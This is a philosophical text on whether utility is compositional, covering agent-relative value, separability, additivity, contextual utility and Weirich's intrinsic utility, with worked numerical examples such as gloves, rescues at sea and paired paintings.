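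Regan also thinks that evaluator relativity would have bad effects in practice. If Jones asks Smith whose child to help, the theory requires Smith to recommend Smith's child, although it requires Jones to help his own. It can also lead both parents to do worse by their own standards. Suppose that each can give a benefit of 2 to their own child or 3 to the other's child, and that each counts benefits to their own child double. Whatever the other does, each does better by helping their own child, which adds 4 rather than 3. If both do so, the outcome is worth 4 + 2 = 6 to each of them. If both helped the other's child, it would be worth 6 + 3 = 9.

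These are serious problems for a morality that tells people what to aim at. They are not an objection to relative utility understood as strength of desire, because two rational parents could have these preferences and be in this predicament.

Schroeder argues that we don't yet understand what "good relative to" means. It can't mean "good for", because keeping a promise may be bad for the person who made it. It can't mean "good according to" either, because Franz's duty would then depend on his false belief that his murder is worse than the other two put together. Defenders could treat it as a technical term whose meaning comes entirely from the theory, but Schroeder says the theory is then no more attractive than one that tells everyone to promote what is "orange-relative-to" them.

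Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues against Portmore's claim that the relative theory keeps consequentialism's most attractive idea, that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome. Suppose that "good" refers to what is good relative to the speaker, much as "I" refers to the speaker. If Ann says that everyone may always bring about the best outcome, she means the outcome that is best relative to Ann. But under the theory, Ben should bring about the outcome that is best relative to Ben, so Ann's statement is false whenever the two outcomes differ.

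In reply, Portmore uses fitting attitudes to explain what relative and neutral goodness have in common. Something is good relative to Ann if it is fitting for Ann to desire it, and simply good if it is fitting for everyone to desire it. Schroeder objects that these definitions rule out the cases that relative value was meant to explain. On these definitions, if the outcome with one murder is better than the outcome with two, then it is fitting for everyone, including Franz, to prefer it, so it cannot be worse relative to Franz.

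Smith's definition of neutral value avoids this problem. A feature that makes a state good or bad is neutral if we can describe it without mentioning the person for whom the state is good or bad. The number of murders is a neutral feature, but "a murder committed by me" is not, and for Franz the relative badness of committing a murder himself can outweigh the neutral badness of the extra murder. Cullity objects by describing a race between two equally deserving runners, each of whom should want to win. Someone might coherently think that a tie would be neutrally best, even though it isn't best relative to anyone. Cullity therefore defines neutral value by what it would be fitting for a suitably impartial spectator to favour. The spectator can prefer the tie and prefer one murder to two, while the runners and Franz have different preferences.

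Cullity's account gives relative goodness a clear meaning, but whether anything is good in this relative sense depends on which attitudes are fitting. The special duties of parents don't settle this, because a parent can accept them and still be a nonrelativist about goodness. Regan points out that many parents who help their own child would say that the same benefit to a neighbour's child would be just as good, but that they are entitled to help their own.

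### Keeping the agent fixed

Compositionality doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, provided that we consider one agent at a time. Suppose that Ann and Ben each have a child in danger at sea, and that their utilities are as follows:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue of Ann's child | 10 | 4 |
| Rescue of Ben's child | 4 | 10 |
| Both rescues | 14 | 14 |

Utility is additive for each parent, since

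U_a(x, y) = U_a(x) + U_a(y)

whether a is Ann or Ben. But suppose someone takes the utility of each rescue from the parent whose child it is. Adding Ann's 10 to Ben's 10 gives 20, which is nobody's utility for the two rescues. The agent must therefore be the same for the parts and the whole.

The figure of 20 also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we double all Ben's numbers, the rescues are worth 8 and 20 to him separately and 28 together, so his utilities still add up. But the mixed sum rises to 30, although nobody's desires have changed. Someone who can compare the strengths of Ann's and Ben's desires might add their utilities for both rescues, 14 and 14, to get a social total of 28. That adds two people's utilities for the same whole, rather than one person's utilities for its parts.

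Switching agents can also create false counterexamples to compositionality. Suppose that Ann loses her boat in a rescue, and that this loss is worth −1 to her. Her own child's rescue together with the loss is worth 9 to her, and the rescue of Ben's child together with the same loss is worth 3. The two rescues are not equally good for Ann, but both would be worth 10 if we scored each by its utility for the rescued child's parent. Replacing one part with an equally good one would then seem to lower the utility of the whole.

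A nonrelativist might try to remove the relativity by including the agent in the part. "My own child's rescue" is worth 10 to both parents, and "another person's child's rescue" is worth 4 to both. Cullity mentions Brown's proposal to rank centred worlds, possible worlds with a particular individual marked in each. Ann and Ben could then share a single ranking. But the agent must still be kept fixed, because the parts and the whole must have the same individual marked. Otherwise, adding "my own child's rescue" with Ann marked to "my own child's rescue" with Ben marked gives 20 again.

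### Whether agents can combine utilities differently

Ann and Ben both add, but other people may not. Suppose that Cora, like Ann, gives the two rescues utilities of 10 and 4, but gives both together only 12. If the same function F had to work for everyone, F(10, 4) would have to be both 14 and 12. Each person's utility may still be compositional if we allow each agent a has a separate function F_a:

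U_a(x, y) = F_a(U_a(x), U_a(y)).

Compositionality would be empty if every whole had its own function, but Cora's function must work for all the wholes she evaluates. If another pair of parts also has utilities of 10 and 4 for her but the pair is worth 13, her utility isn't compositional.

Weirich's argument from a norm of indifference supports only this weaker claim, because Ann and Cora can both obey the norm while combining utilities by different rules. A theorist who wants one rule for all rational agents needs a further argument, for example that rationality requires everyone to add utilities. Without a shared rule, knowing how Ann combines utilities doesn't help to calculate a whole's utility for Cora.

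It can also be unclear whether two agents use the same rule. Suppose a person combines utilities by the rule u + v + uv, as in the example of the meal and the concert. If we double all of that person's utilities, which changes only the unit, the rule becomes u + v + uv/2, though the person's desires are the same. Adding the two utilities or taking the higher one doesn't cause this problem, because doubling both utilities doubles the result. For other rules, we can't say whether two people combine utilities in the same way until we can compare their units.

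### Background considerations and descriptions

Utility also depends on what the agent takes into account, so it can vary even when the agent and the surroundings stay the same. A renter may want a large flat less after considering the likely rent. These considerations, like the agent, must be the same for the parts and the whole. Suppose that a flat's size is worth 3 and its location 2, considering only what each implies. The whole flat, evaluated with its likely rent in mind, might be worth 0 instead of 5. This isn't a counterexample to additivity, because the rent affected only the evaluation of the whole. Weirich's intrinsic utility avoids such mismatches because it depends only on what a proposition implies, whether the proposition describes a part or a whole.

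Weirich also holds that an option's utility is relative to how we specify the option, even for agents who reason perfectly and lack only information about the world. This doesn't excuse a patient whose choice depends on whether the surgeon counts survivors or deaths, because a little arithmetic would correct that patient.

Suppose Ben can press a red button, which launches a lifeboat that will save his child, or a green button, which does nothing. He thinks the green button is equally likely to be the one that launches the boat. If the rescue is worth 10 to him, "I press the button that launches the boat" has a utility of 10, and "I press the red button" has a utility of 5. These sentences describe the same act, but Ben can't discover this by thinking harder. Schwarz raises a related point about a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which the properties an agent attends to can vary.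 To explain framing effects, Schwarz says, the model would have to distinguish properties more finely than usual.

Weirich therefore revises the standard laws of utility so that they apply to propositions under particular specifications, with the standard laws as special cases. Compositionality then requires us to describe an act in the same way when we evaluate it and when we evaluate the wholes that contain it. Suppose that Ben will also receive a small reward, worth 1, whichever button he presses. Pressing the red button and receiving the reward is worth 6 to him, and pressing the button that launches the boat and receiving the reward is worth 11. Both totals are correct if the act has a utility of 5 under the first description and 10 under the second, but one would have to be wrong if the act had a single utility.

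## Which assumptions can be dropped while the others stay

Some of the five assumptions can fail alone, while others bring a second one down with them. A small model is enough to tell which. A day consists of a morning worth m and an evening worth e, where both numbers are positive and any morning can precede any evening. The utility of the day is m + e. Neither half divides into smaller valuable parts, each half is worth the same whatever the other is like, and everyone agrees about the numbers. Compositionality and all five assumptions then hold. Each later row of this table changes one feature of the model:

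| Change | Utility of the day | Compositionality | Separability | Additivity | Atomism | Invariance | Nonrelativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | m + e | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The halves enhance each other | m + e + me | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Too much excitement spoils the day | m + e if that is at most 3, otherwise m − e | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
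| Variety earns a bonus | m + e, plus 1 if the activities differ | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The halves divide without end | m + e | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ann and Ben value the halves differently | m + 2e for Ann, 2m + e for Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A good morning makes the evening worth more | m + e(1 + m) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Variety makes the evening worth more | m + e, or m + (e + 1) if the activities differ | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

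In the last two rows, the function takes the evening's utility after that particular morning. In the other rows, each half has the same utility in context as in isolation.

### The chain from additivity to compositionality

For fixed isolated utilities, additivity implies that each half is separable from the other, and this mutual separability implies compositionality, because equally good halves are then interchangeable. So dropping separability requires dropping additivity, and dropping compositionality requires dropping both.

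Neither implication works in reverse. Under the formula m + e + me, the day's value rises whenever either half improves, so both halves are separable, but a morning worth 1 and an evening worth 2 make a day worth 5, not their sum, 3. In the row about excitement, which adapts Weirich's example about a world's past and future, a day is worth the sum of its halves unless that sum passes a limit, in which case it is worth 0. After a morning worth 1, an evening worth 1 makes the day worth 2 and an evening worth 2 makes it worth 3. After a morning worth 2, an evening worth 1 makes the day worth 3, but an evening worth 2 takes the sum past the limit and makes it worth 0. One function gives all these totals, so compositionality holds, but separability fails because a better evening can make the day worse.

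The bonus for variety violates every assumption in the chain. Suppose that swimming and reading are each worth 2 at any time of day. A day of swimming twice is worth 4, but a day of swimming and then reading is worth 5, so F(2, 2) would have to equal both 4 and 5.

Additivity implies separability, which implies compositionality, so only four of the eight combinations of these assumptions are possible. The first four rows of the table show one each. An objection to additivity, such as that two goods enhance each other, may therefore leave the other two assumptions intact. But a pair of days like the swimmer's, with equally good halves and unequal totals, refutes all three.

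### Atomism and nonrelativism

Atomism is independent of the chain. If each half is a continuous stretch of pleasure, it has no smallest valuable part, yet every day has the same utility as before. With the bonus for variety, the halves are indivisible but compositionality still fails. The atomism column records only whether the parts are indivisible. "Atomism" could also mean that the utilities of the indivisible parts determine the utility of every whole. That stronger claim includes compositionality for the finest division, so it fails if compositionality fails for that division.

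Nonrelativism can be dropped while compositionality stays. Suppose Ann counts each unit of pleasure as 1 in the morning and 2 in the evening, and Ben does the reverse. A day with 3 units in the morning and 1 in the evening is worth 5 to Ann and 7 to Ben. If the amounts are swapped, the day is worth 7 to Ann and 5 to Ben. They disagree about which day is better, although each of them adds the values of the morning and the evening. Compositionality can also fail when people agree, since everyone could give the same bonus for variety.

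We could also describe Ann and Ben as agreeing that the halves are worth m and e but combining them by different rules. Nonrelativism would then hold for the halves, though not for whole days, and additivity would fail for both people, since m + 2e is not the sum of m and e. If utility is strength of desire, the two descriptions make different claims. If Ann wants an evening by itself twice as strongly as a morning with the same amount of pleasure, the factor of 2 belongs to the utility of the evening rather than to her rule for combining the halves.

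### Trading additivity for invariance

Two rows of the table assign the same utility to every possible day, because

m + e + me = m + e(1 + m).

If a morning is worth 1 and an evening is worth 2 in isolation, a total utility of 5 for the two together can be described in two ways. The first description keeps invariance and gives up additivity: both halves keep their isolated utilities, and the combination adds 1 × 2 = 2, so the total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The second keeps additivity and gives up invariance: the evening is worth 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 after such a morning, so the total is 1 + 4 = 5.

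Invariance and additivity cannot both hold if a day is worth 5 and its halves are worth 1 and 2 in isolation. Invariance would keep the halves at 1 and 2 in any day that contains them, and additivity would then make the day worth 3. Fletcher calls the combination of the two assumptions "value atomism", a different sense of the term from Weirich's. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* says that the combination has absurd consequences, so we must reject one of the assumptions, and that Moore and Dancy reject different ones.

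The trade can also take several forms. We could assign the extra 2 units to the morning, making it worth 3 and leaving the evening at 2. Or we could divide them equally, making the morning worth 2 and the evening 3. Both add up to 5, so we can't tell from the total which half has gained. As with malicious pleasure, the evidence has to come from our attitudes to the parts.

If utilities only represent a ranking, we can keep both assumptions by switching to a logarithmic scale, as with the meal and the concert. But no change of scale lets us keep both when variety matters. Reading is better in the evening after a morning swim, and swimming is better after a morning of reading, so no fixed utilities for the two evening activities can produce both rankings.

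Numbers that depend on context can represent a preference for varied days. In the last row of the table, an evening of reading is worth 3 after a morning swim and 2 after a morning of reading, while an evening swim is worth 2 after a morning swim and 3 after a morning of reading. The morning is always worth 2, so a varied day totals 5 and a monotonous one 4. Utility is now additive but not separable, since neither evening is better after every morning. If we know the morning, we can still rank evenings by their worth after it, and this ranking agrees with the ranking of days that start with that morning. Separability was useful because it let us rank evenings without knowing the morning.

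Additivity therefore guarantees separability only if the utilities in the sum stay fixed. Compositionality also depends on which utilities are used. It failed for the varied and monotonous days when F took isolated utilities, but it holds when F takes contextual ones, though each day's value is unchanged. Anyone who claims that compositionality is independent of separability, or that it survives without invariance, has to specify which utilities F takes.

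### What matters and how it matters

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) separate similar features in theories about which actions are permissible. They represent such a theory by a relevance function N and a weighing relation ⊵. The function assigns to each context K the set N(K) of properties that matter in it. S ⊵ S′ means that the set of properties S weighs at least as much as the set S′. An option is permissible in a context if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available option.

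They define relativism by the first component alone. A theory is universalist if N(K) is the same in every context, and relativist if it varies. Holism depends only on the second component. A theory is atomistic if, for any comparable sets S and S′ and any set T that overlaps with neither,

S ⊵ S′ if and only if S ∪ T ⊵ S′ ∪ T,

provided that the enlarged sets are also comparable. It is holistic if it violates this condition. Additivity is the special case in which every property has a numerical weight, and S ⊵ S′ if and only if the weights in S sum to at least as much as those in S′. What Dietrich and List call atomism is thus a form of separability, and it doesn't require indivisible properties.

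Holism and relativism are independent on these definitions. Someone who always cares about which activities fill the morning and the evening, and prefers variety, is a holist but not a relativist. Someone who cares only about the total amount of work on weekdays, and only about the total amount of pleasure at weekends, is a relativist but not a holist. A theory can also be both. Dancy writes that the illegality of an act is a reason against it in some contexts and a reason for it in others, for example when the act is a protest against a law that interferes with private life. Dietrich and List think this entails holism and seems to entail relativism too.

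The verdict on an option can change with its surroundings even if what matters, and how it matters, stays the same. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest may politely take any slice of cake except the largest. The guest may take the medium slice when there is also a large one, but not when the only alternative is a small one. No single ranking of the slices explains this, because medium and small would have to rank equally when there are three slices, and small would have to rank above medium when there are two. A theory on which politeness matters in every context, and always in the same way, does explain it, because taking the medium slice is polite in the first case and greedy in the second.

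Agent-relativity can take two forms in this framework, because a context includes the agent as well as the available options and other circumstances. First, N(K) may vary with the agent, which is a special case of relativism. For example, an egoistic theory might make only Ann's welfare relevant when Ann chooses, and only Ben's when Ben does. Second, N(K) may be the same for everyone but contain properties such as "the agent's own welfare is 5", which the same option can have when Ann chooses and lack when Ben does. Both versions of egoism permit the same actions, but Dietrich and List classify the second form as non-consequentialist because they define consequentialism as the view that only properties an option has in every context matter.

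One of their examples has the same structure as Ann's and Ben's days. Alf is the father of Alfie, whose welfare is a, and Bert is the father of Bertie, whose welfare is b. Each father should promote both children's welfare but count his own child's double, so Alf should maximise 2a + b and Bert a + 2b. We can represent this by letting the weighing relation differ between the two fathers, or by keeping a single weighing relation and making the agent's identity one of the relevant properties. We can also describe the options in terms of "the welfare of the agent's child" and "the welfare of the other child", and give both fathers the same formula, with double weight on the first. Again, what each father should do is the same on every version.

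Dietrich and List show that every relativist theory they can represent has a universalist counterpart that permits the same actions, though the counterpart may have to count properties that depend on the context, such as politeness. Holism is harder to remove, although an atomistic version always exists if we may introduce any property we like. For the swimmer, we could add the property of being a varied day, with a weight of 1, so that the swim, the reading and the variety sum to 5. In the extreme case, each option in each context has a single relevant property, namely being that very option in that context. Dietrich and List regard such versions as unilluminating, and hold that the difference between atomism and holism is substantive only once we have settled which properties are admissible. The table likewise depends on a fixed division of the day into two halves. If variety counted as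 a third part, the swimmer's utilities would be additive.

Dietrich and List compare theories that permit the same actions to scientific theories that fit the same observations, and argue that anyone who cares about moral reasons should still want to know which theory is right. But it may be unclear how to settle this. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, complains that they give no informative account of what makes a property relevant. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model on which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. We can exclude this model by stipulating that a property is relevant only if it is a reason for your preference, but then we can't use relevance to explain what reasons are.

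Schwarz adds that not every reason for a choice belongs among the relevant properties. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but few people care about rain for its own sake when deciding whether to take one. They want to stay dry and to have their hands free. Which properties are treated as the parts of an outcome affects which assumptions seem to fail. If the parts are the umbrella and the weather, separability fails, because carrying an umbrella is better than leaving it at home on a wet day and worse on a dry one. If the parts are dryness and free hands, each may improve the outcome whether or not the other is present.

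## How a compositional utility can have parts that depend on context or agent

A utility can be compositional even if its parts are worth different amounts to different people and in different surroundings. For a whole with two parts, the general form is

U_a(x, y | c) = F(U_a(x | c), U_a(y | c)).

Here a is the agent and c is the context, which may include the weather or what the agent already owns. The same a and c appear on both sides of the equation.

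### One agent and one context at a time

Suppose Ann is packing for a picnic. In the rain an umbrella is worth 8 to her and sunglasses 0, and in sunshine the values are reversed. A book is worth 3 in any weather. On a wet day the umbrella and the book are worth 11 together, and the sunglasses and the book are worth 3, so the utility of each pair is the sum of the utilities of its parts. Replacing the umbrella with the sunglasses that day lowers the total by 8, but this doesn't violate interchange of equals, because the two items aren't equal in the rain. It would seem to violate it if someone scored the umbrella by its utility in the rain and the sunglasses by their utility in sunshine, since both would then be worth 8. Scoring one part by Ann's desires and another by Ben's leads to the same mistake, as it did with the two rescues at sea.

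Weirich holds that a complete claim of compositionality specifies a division, a range of wholes and a context. This leaves open whether the function F must be the same in every context. Suppose two courses of a dinner are worth 3 and 4 to Ann whether or not she has company. The dinner is worth 7 if she eats alone and 9 if she eats with friends. One function fits her solitary dinners and another her dinners with friends, but no single function fits both, since F(3, 4) would have to be both 7 and 9. If one function applies in every context, the context can change the utility of a whole only by changing the utilities of its parts. We could restore a single function by counting the company as a third part of the dinner, worth 2.

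A theorist who allows a separate function for each context claims less as the contexts get narrower, and claims nothing if each whole has its own context.

### Three repairs for the gloves

Isolated utilities could not settle the value of a pair of gloves. Let a single glove now be worth 1 on its own, two gloves for the same hand 2, and a matched pair 10. There are three ways to use context to repair the example:

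| Repair | Left glove with right glove | Left glove with left glove |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the context: the person already has a left glove | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Write the context into the part | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Count the match as a further part | 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If we fix the context, a right glove is worth 9 to someone who already has a left one, and another left glove is worth 1. The two are no longer equal, so interchange of equals doesn't apply to them. For someone who already has a right glove, the values are reversed. As with the shoes, the rule U(x) + U(y | x) gives the correct totals, but it departs from the general form because it evaluates x alone and y given x. Replacing x with a glove of equal isolated utility may therefore also change U(y | x).

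If we write the context into the part, "a right glove that joins a left one" is worth 5 and "a right glove that joins another right one" is worth 1. These more specific parts have the same utility wherever they occur, so invariance holds again. But compositionality now holds partly because we can no longer make the exchange that tested it. "A left glove that joins a right one" is also worth 5, but it can't replace the right glove in a matched pair, because the remaining glove is a left one.

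If we count the match as a further part, the gloves can keep their isolated utilities of 1. Exchanging the right glove for a left one then removes two parts, the glove and the match, and adds only one. Weirich's proviso about interchange is that the new part must not generate an additional part. This excludes the reverse exchange, which creates a match.

However, people want matched gloves to keep both hands warm, not for the sake of the match. If we take the warmth of each hand as the parts, two left gloves leave one part at zero, while a matched pair doesn't. Because these inputs differ, a function can assign the matched pair a much higher utility without any contextual utilities.

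### When every valuation becomes compositional

All three repairs are open to abuse. Take any valuation V of wholes with two parts, however strange, and let the context of each part include the whole it belongs to. Then assign each part half the value of that whole:

U(x | x, y) = U(y | x, y) = V(x, y)/2.

Suppose each part of a two-part whole has a utility equal to half the value of the whole, V(x, y). The two utilities then always add up to V(x, y). If a picnic of bread and cheese is worth 7, the bread and the cheese are worth 3.5 each. If bread with ice cream is worth 4, the bread in that context is worth 2. So if any difference between wholes may count as a difference in context, every valuation is compositional, and even additive.

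Decision theorists have long complained about a similar move, redescribing the prizes in Allais's gambles to protect expected utility theory. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote several objections in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* Howard Raiffa objected that with such flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

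Baccelli and Mongin add that such redescriptions are often incomplete. A person who gambles and wins nothing may regret turning down a certain million, but a person who takes the million may also regret it if the gamble would have paid five million. Once we include both regrets, the result depends on how they balance. When Baccelli and Mongin fill in the details with existing theories of regret and disappointment, they find that they can preserve the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's preferences, but not both.

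They also object that a redescribed axiom often holds only because it no longer applies to anything. Sen's polite guest takes the medium slice of cake when there is a larger one but not when it is the largest. A standard axiom requires that an option chosen from a large menu still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. If we limit the axiom to options that politeness permits, the guest satisfies it, but only because politeness forbids the medium slice when the large one is missing. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a redescription on which the axiom implies the guest's choice. The redescription of the gloves has the same weakness, since it satisfies interchange by ruling out the exchange.

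Describing parts more finely doesn't by itself make compositionality trivial. Someone could classify dollar bills by their serial numbers instead of just counting them. If every bill is worth 1 to this person, compositionality now requires that any bill can replace any other in any whole without changing the whole's utility, which is a stronger claim. Compositionality becomes empty only if we may also assign each bill, in each wallet, whatever utility gives the right totals. A limit on context therefore has to restrict which differences can affect a part's utility.

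Weirich's approach to intrinsic utility suggests one such limit. He assumes that agents have basic intrinsic attitudes, which are desires and aversions that don't derive from other attitudes, and that these concern parts of worlds rather than only whole worlds. He adds up the utilities of these attitudes' realisations. On this approach, a feature of the context counts only if the agent cares about it for its own sake. Variety would count for a swimmer who values variety itself, but a match between gloves would not count for someone who only wants warm hands.

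Broome limits the role of context by asking what a person could justify. His example in *Weighing Goods* is Maurice, whose preferences form a cycle. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, so it differs from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. If we distinguish the two, he can rank staying at home instead of Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering last.

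But we could break up any cycle in this way, so Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If nothing justifies preferring an odd serial number to an even one, dollar bills that differ only in this respect count as the same outcome. Broome also considers a variant in which we may distinguish the bills, but rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. This variant suits compositionality better because it keeps the bills as distinct outcomes and requires that exchanging one for the other make no difference.

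James Dreier objects that a preference someone could justify may not be the one that moved the agent. If a guest takes the medium slice out of carelessness, the choice doesn't become consistent just because politeness would have justified it. Baccelli and Mongin therefore think it is better to distinguish outcomes only when the agent actually has a preference between them. They admit that this can be hard to establish. We can ask a guest about politeness, but someone who has just chosen between two gambles may not know whether winning nothing in one is worse than winning nothing in the other.

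Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all nontrivial limits on how outcomes may be redescribed. Suppose a person irrationally prefers one of two outcomes and would pay to get it. On Broome's proposal, her utility function can't distinguish the outcomes, so paying violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks that she acts just as her desires recommend and that the desire itself is irrational. He considers the dispute largely verbal, because many economists want a theory that predicts behaviour from a utility function for material goods, while philosophers usually want utility to represent everything the agent ultimately cares about. He accepts that the philosophers' theory is compatible with any behaviour, since someone's only goal might be to behave in that way.

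This result is not a problem for Schwarz, because his theory is about how to pursue goals, whatever they are. But a claim that utility is compositional is supposed to exclude some valuations, so it needs a constraint on which features count. The agent's desires can supply one if we include a feature only when there is other evidence that the agent wants it, as there is with focus and just deserts. Whether Broome or Schwarz is right about irrational preferences matters little for Weirich's theory, because it uses the desires of a rational ideal agent, who has no such preferences.

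### Music, paintings and punishment

Even if these limits work, contextual utility may not give us everything we want from addition. Carlson argues that it doesn't rescue additive measurement, by which we measure lengths and masses. Such measurement requires monotonicity:

a is better than b if and only if a with c is better than b with c.

This is a form of separability, which additivity implies. An example from Roderick Chisholm seems to violate it. Let a and c be two beautiful paintings that are exactly alike, and let b be a beautiful piece of music. Contemplating a is slightly better than contemplating b. Yet contemplating the music and a painting seems better than contemplating two paintings that look the same.

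Someone who thinks, as Dancy does, that value depends on context can reply that the music becomes better than the second painting when it accompanies the first. To test this reply, Carlson distinguishes two versions of monotonicity. The version that applies across situations requires that if a is better than b in at least one situation, then a with c is better than b with c in every situation, and vice versa. The version that applies within a situation requires only that a is better than b in that situation if and only if a with c is better than b with c in the same situation. A defender of contextual value can give up the first version and hope to keep the second.

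Carlson finds this arbitrary. The painting might instead gain value from the music, or lose value next to its twin. Either would explain why the varied pair is better while leaving a better than b, so monotonicity would fail within the situation too. The only apparent reason to say that the music gains value is that this saves the principle.

A case adapted from Sven Danielsson is worse for the defender. Alf and Beth commit similar and equally bad crimes. It is better for Beth to be punished for her own crime than for Alf's. Let a be Alf's crime, b Beth's crime and c Beth's punishment, so that b with c is better than a with c. If Beth is punished, monotonicity within that situation requires b to be better than a, so her punishment must make her crime less bad than his. It is more natural to say that the crimes are still equally bad and the punishment is less bad when it falls on the guilty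 person, but this violates monotonicity.

There is also a problem if nobody is punished. The two crimes are then equally bad, so monotonicity implies that punishing Beth for her own crime would be no better than punishing her for Alf's. The defender could say that only things that actually happen have value, so the question doesn't arise. But we often compare things that can't both happen, such as Cecil's being happy at noon and his being unhappy at noon. Such comparisons need a scale that covers different situations, which brings back the old problem.

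Without such a scale, a single situation may contain too few combinations to measure anything. Suppose the only combination is b with c, and the order from best to worst is b with c, a, b, c. Values of 5, 4, 3 and 2 fit this order and make the value of b with c the sum of the values of its parts (3 + 2), but values of 10, 4, 3 and 2 fit the order equally well without making it the sum.

This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to build an additive scale from comparisons alone. It is a weaker objection to a compositional utility based on strength of desire. Suppose each crime is worth −10, and Beth's punishment is worth −2 if she committed the crime and −8 if Alf did. The totals are −12 and −18. Both are sums of their parts, but monotonicity fails because the value of the punishment changes. The numbers must be comparable across situations, and we have to find them by some method other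 than combining and comparing wholes, as we would with weights on a balance. Anyone who believes that desires have strengths already accepts that such numbers exist. Carlson's argument shows that they won't behave like lengths and masses, so we can't use those as a model for measuring them.

### Weirich's argument for intrinsic utility

Weirich avoids contextual utilities by using a kind of utility that depends only on what a proposition implies. Suppose a dean is deciding whether to hold a graduation ceremony in a hall or on the lawn. The intrinsic utility of the proposition "the ceremony is on the lawn" reflects only what it implies, such as grass and open air. The comprehensive utility of holding the ceremony there reflects everything that would happen if she did, including wind that drowns out the speeches. If she doesn't know what would happen, the comprehensive utility is a probability-weighted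 average over the possible results. A complete description of a world implies everything that happens in it, so neither kind of utility omits anything when applied to a whole world.

Comprehensive utility is a poor way to evaluate the parts of a world when their utilities will be added, because the comprehensive utility of each part already takes account of the events that would accompany it. If a ceremony's consequences are worth 4 in themselves and the rest of the world is worth 20, the comprehensive utility of the consequences may be 24. Adding 20 for the rest of the world would then count it twice.

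Weirich divides a world into an option's consequences and all other events. We can count an event as a consequence of an option if it would happen given that option but not given some alternative. If the dean can choose only the lawn or the hall for the ceremony, the grass under the guests' chairs is a consequence of choosing the lawn, but the ceremony isn't, because it takes place either way. If she could also cancel the ceremony, it would be a consequence of choosing either place, so the division depends on her alternatives.

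The next premise is the norm that an ideal agent who is intrinsically indifferent between two options' consequences should also be indifferent between their worlds. For example, if two options differ only in which of two dollar bills the agent receives, and she doesn't care which, she shouldn't care which of the two worlds is real. The other events are the same in both worlds, so they give her no reason to prefer either one.

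Weirich also assumes that intrinsic utilities exist and respect intrinsic indifference, so that two things have the same intrinsic utility exactly when the agent is intrinsically indifferent between them. An agent whose desires have no definite strengths fails this condition. Weirich claims only that his results apply to human beings when they are enough like ideal agents in the relevant ways.

Let C₁ and C₂ be the consequences of two options, and let O be the other events. Suppose U(C₁) = U(C₂). Then the agent is indifferent between C₁ and C₂, so by the norm she should be indifferent between the worlds (C₁, O) and (C₂, O). Since utilities respect indifference, U(C₁, O) = U(C₂, O). Exchanging consequences of equal utility therefore doesn't change the utility of the world, and Weirich concludes that intrinsic utility is compositional for this division.

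The argument depends mostly on the norm. In *Separability*, Weirich gives a related argument from reasons. Suppose an agent has basic desires for health and for wisdom, and her desire for health has more weight. Weirich holds that this is so whichever of her other basic desires and aversions are realised, because her reasons for each are independent. He denies that this begs the question, since the independence of reasons is different from the independence of utilities. A critic who thinks that health matters less to a person without friends will say that the reasons aren't independent either. Weirich can answer that the critic's agent wants health partly for what she can do with her friends, so her desire for it isn't basic.

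### Where consequences and other events overlap

An agent may also care about how what she brings about relates to what would have been there anyway. Suppose a collector owns one painting of a pair and can buy either its companion or an unrelated painting. Each painting is worth 5 to her, and having the pair is worth a further 4. If the consequence of each purchase is only that she gets the new painting, the consequences are equally good, and the norm would require her to be indifferent. But she reasonably prefers the companion, because the world in which she buys it is worth 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 and the other is worth only 10.

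The completion of the pair could be counted as a consequence too, since it happens only if she buys the companion, but the problem would remain. "The pair is complete" implies that she owns the first painting, which is one of the other events. If intrinsic utility covers everything the consequences imply, these consequences are worth 14, because they include both paintings. Now suppose she could instead buy a masterpiece worth 14 by itself. Together with the painting she already owns, it makes a world worth 19. The two purchases have equally good consequences, but F(14, 5) would have to be both 14 and 19. The norm would again require indifference between two worlds that clearly differ in value.

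The division therefore has to prevent overlap. We could count only what the purchase adds, which is 5 for the companion and 4 for completing the pair. F(9, 5) is then 14, and the masterpiece is no longer a problem. But 9 is what the companion is worth given that she owns the first painting, so it is a contextual utility. Brown's method for overlapping propositions would assign the 9 to "either she doesn't own the first painting or she owns the complete pair". This proposition no longer implies that she owns the first painting, but it is hard to see why anyone should want it to be true to exactly that degree. We could also make the relation between the paintings a third part of the world, separate from the consequences and the other events. The norm would then have to require indifference between the relations as well as between the consequences.

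Such relations are common. Keeping a promise implies that someone made it. If the dean uses the ceremony to honour a retiring professor, the honour implies her years of teaching, which the dean can no longer affect. An agent who wants such things for their own sake needs a way to value them without counting the value of the past twice.

### When the other events are the same for every option

On this definition of consequences, all the options in a decision share the same other events. This makes the norm plausible but limits what it can establish. Suppose a past O is worth 20, and consequences C₁ and C₂ are worth 4 each. The dean values both resulting worlds equally, at 24, as the norm requires. If the past had been O′, also worth 20, she would have valued both worlds at 27. She obeys the norm in each decision, yet F(4, 20) would have to be both 24 and 27.

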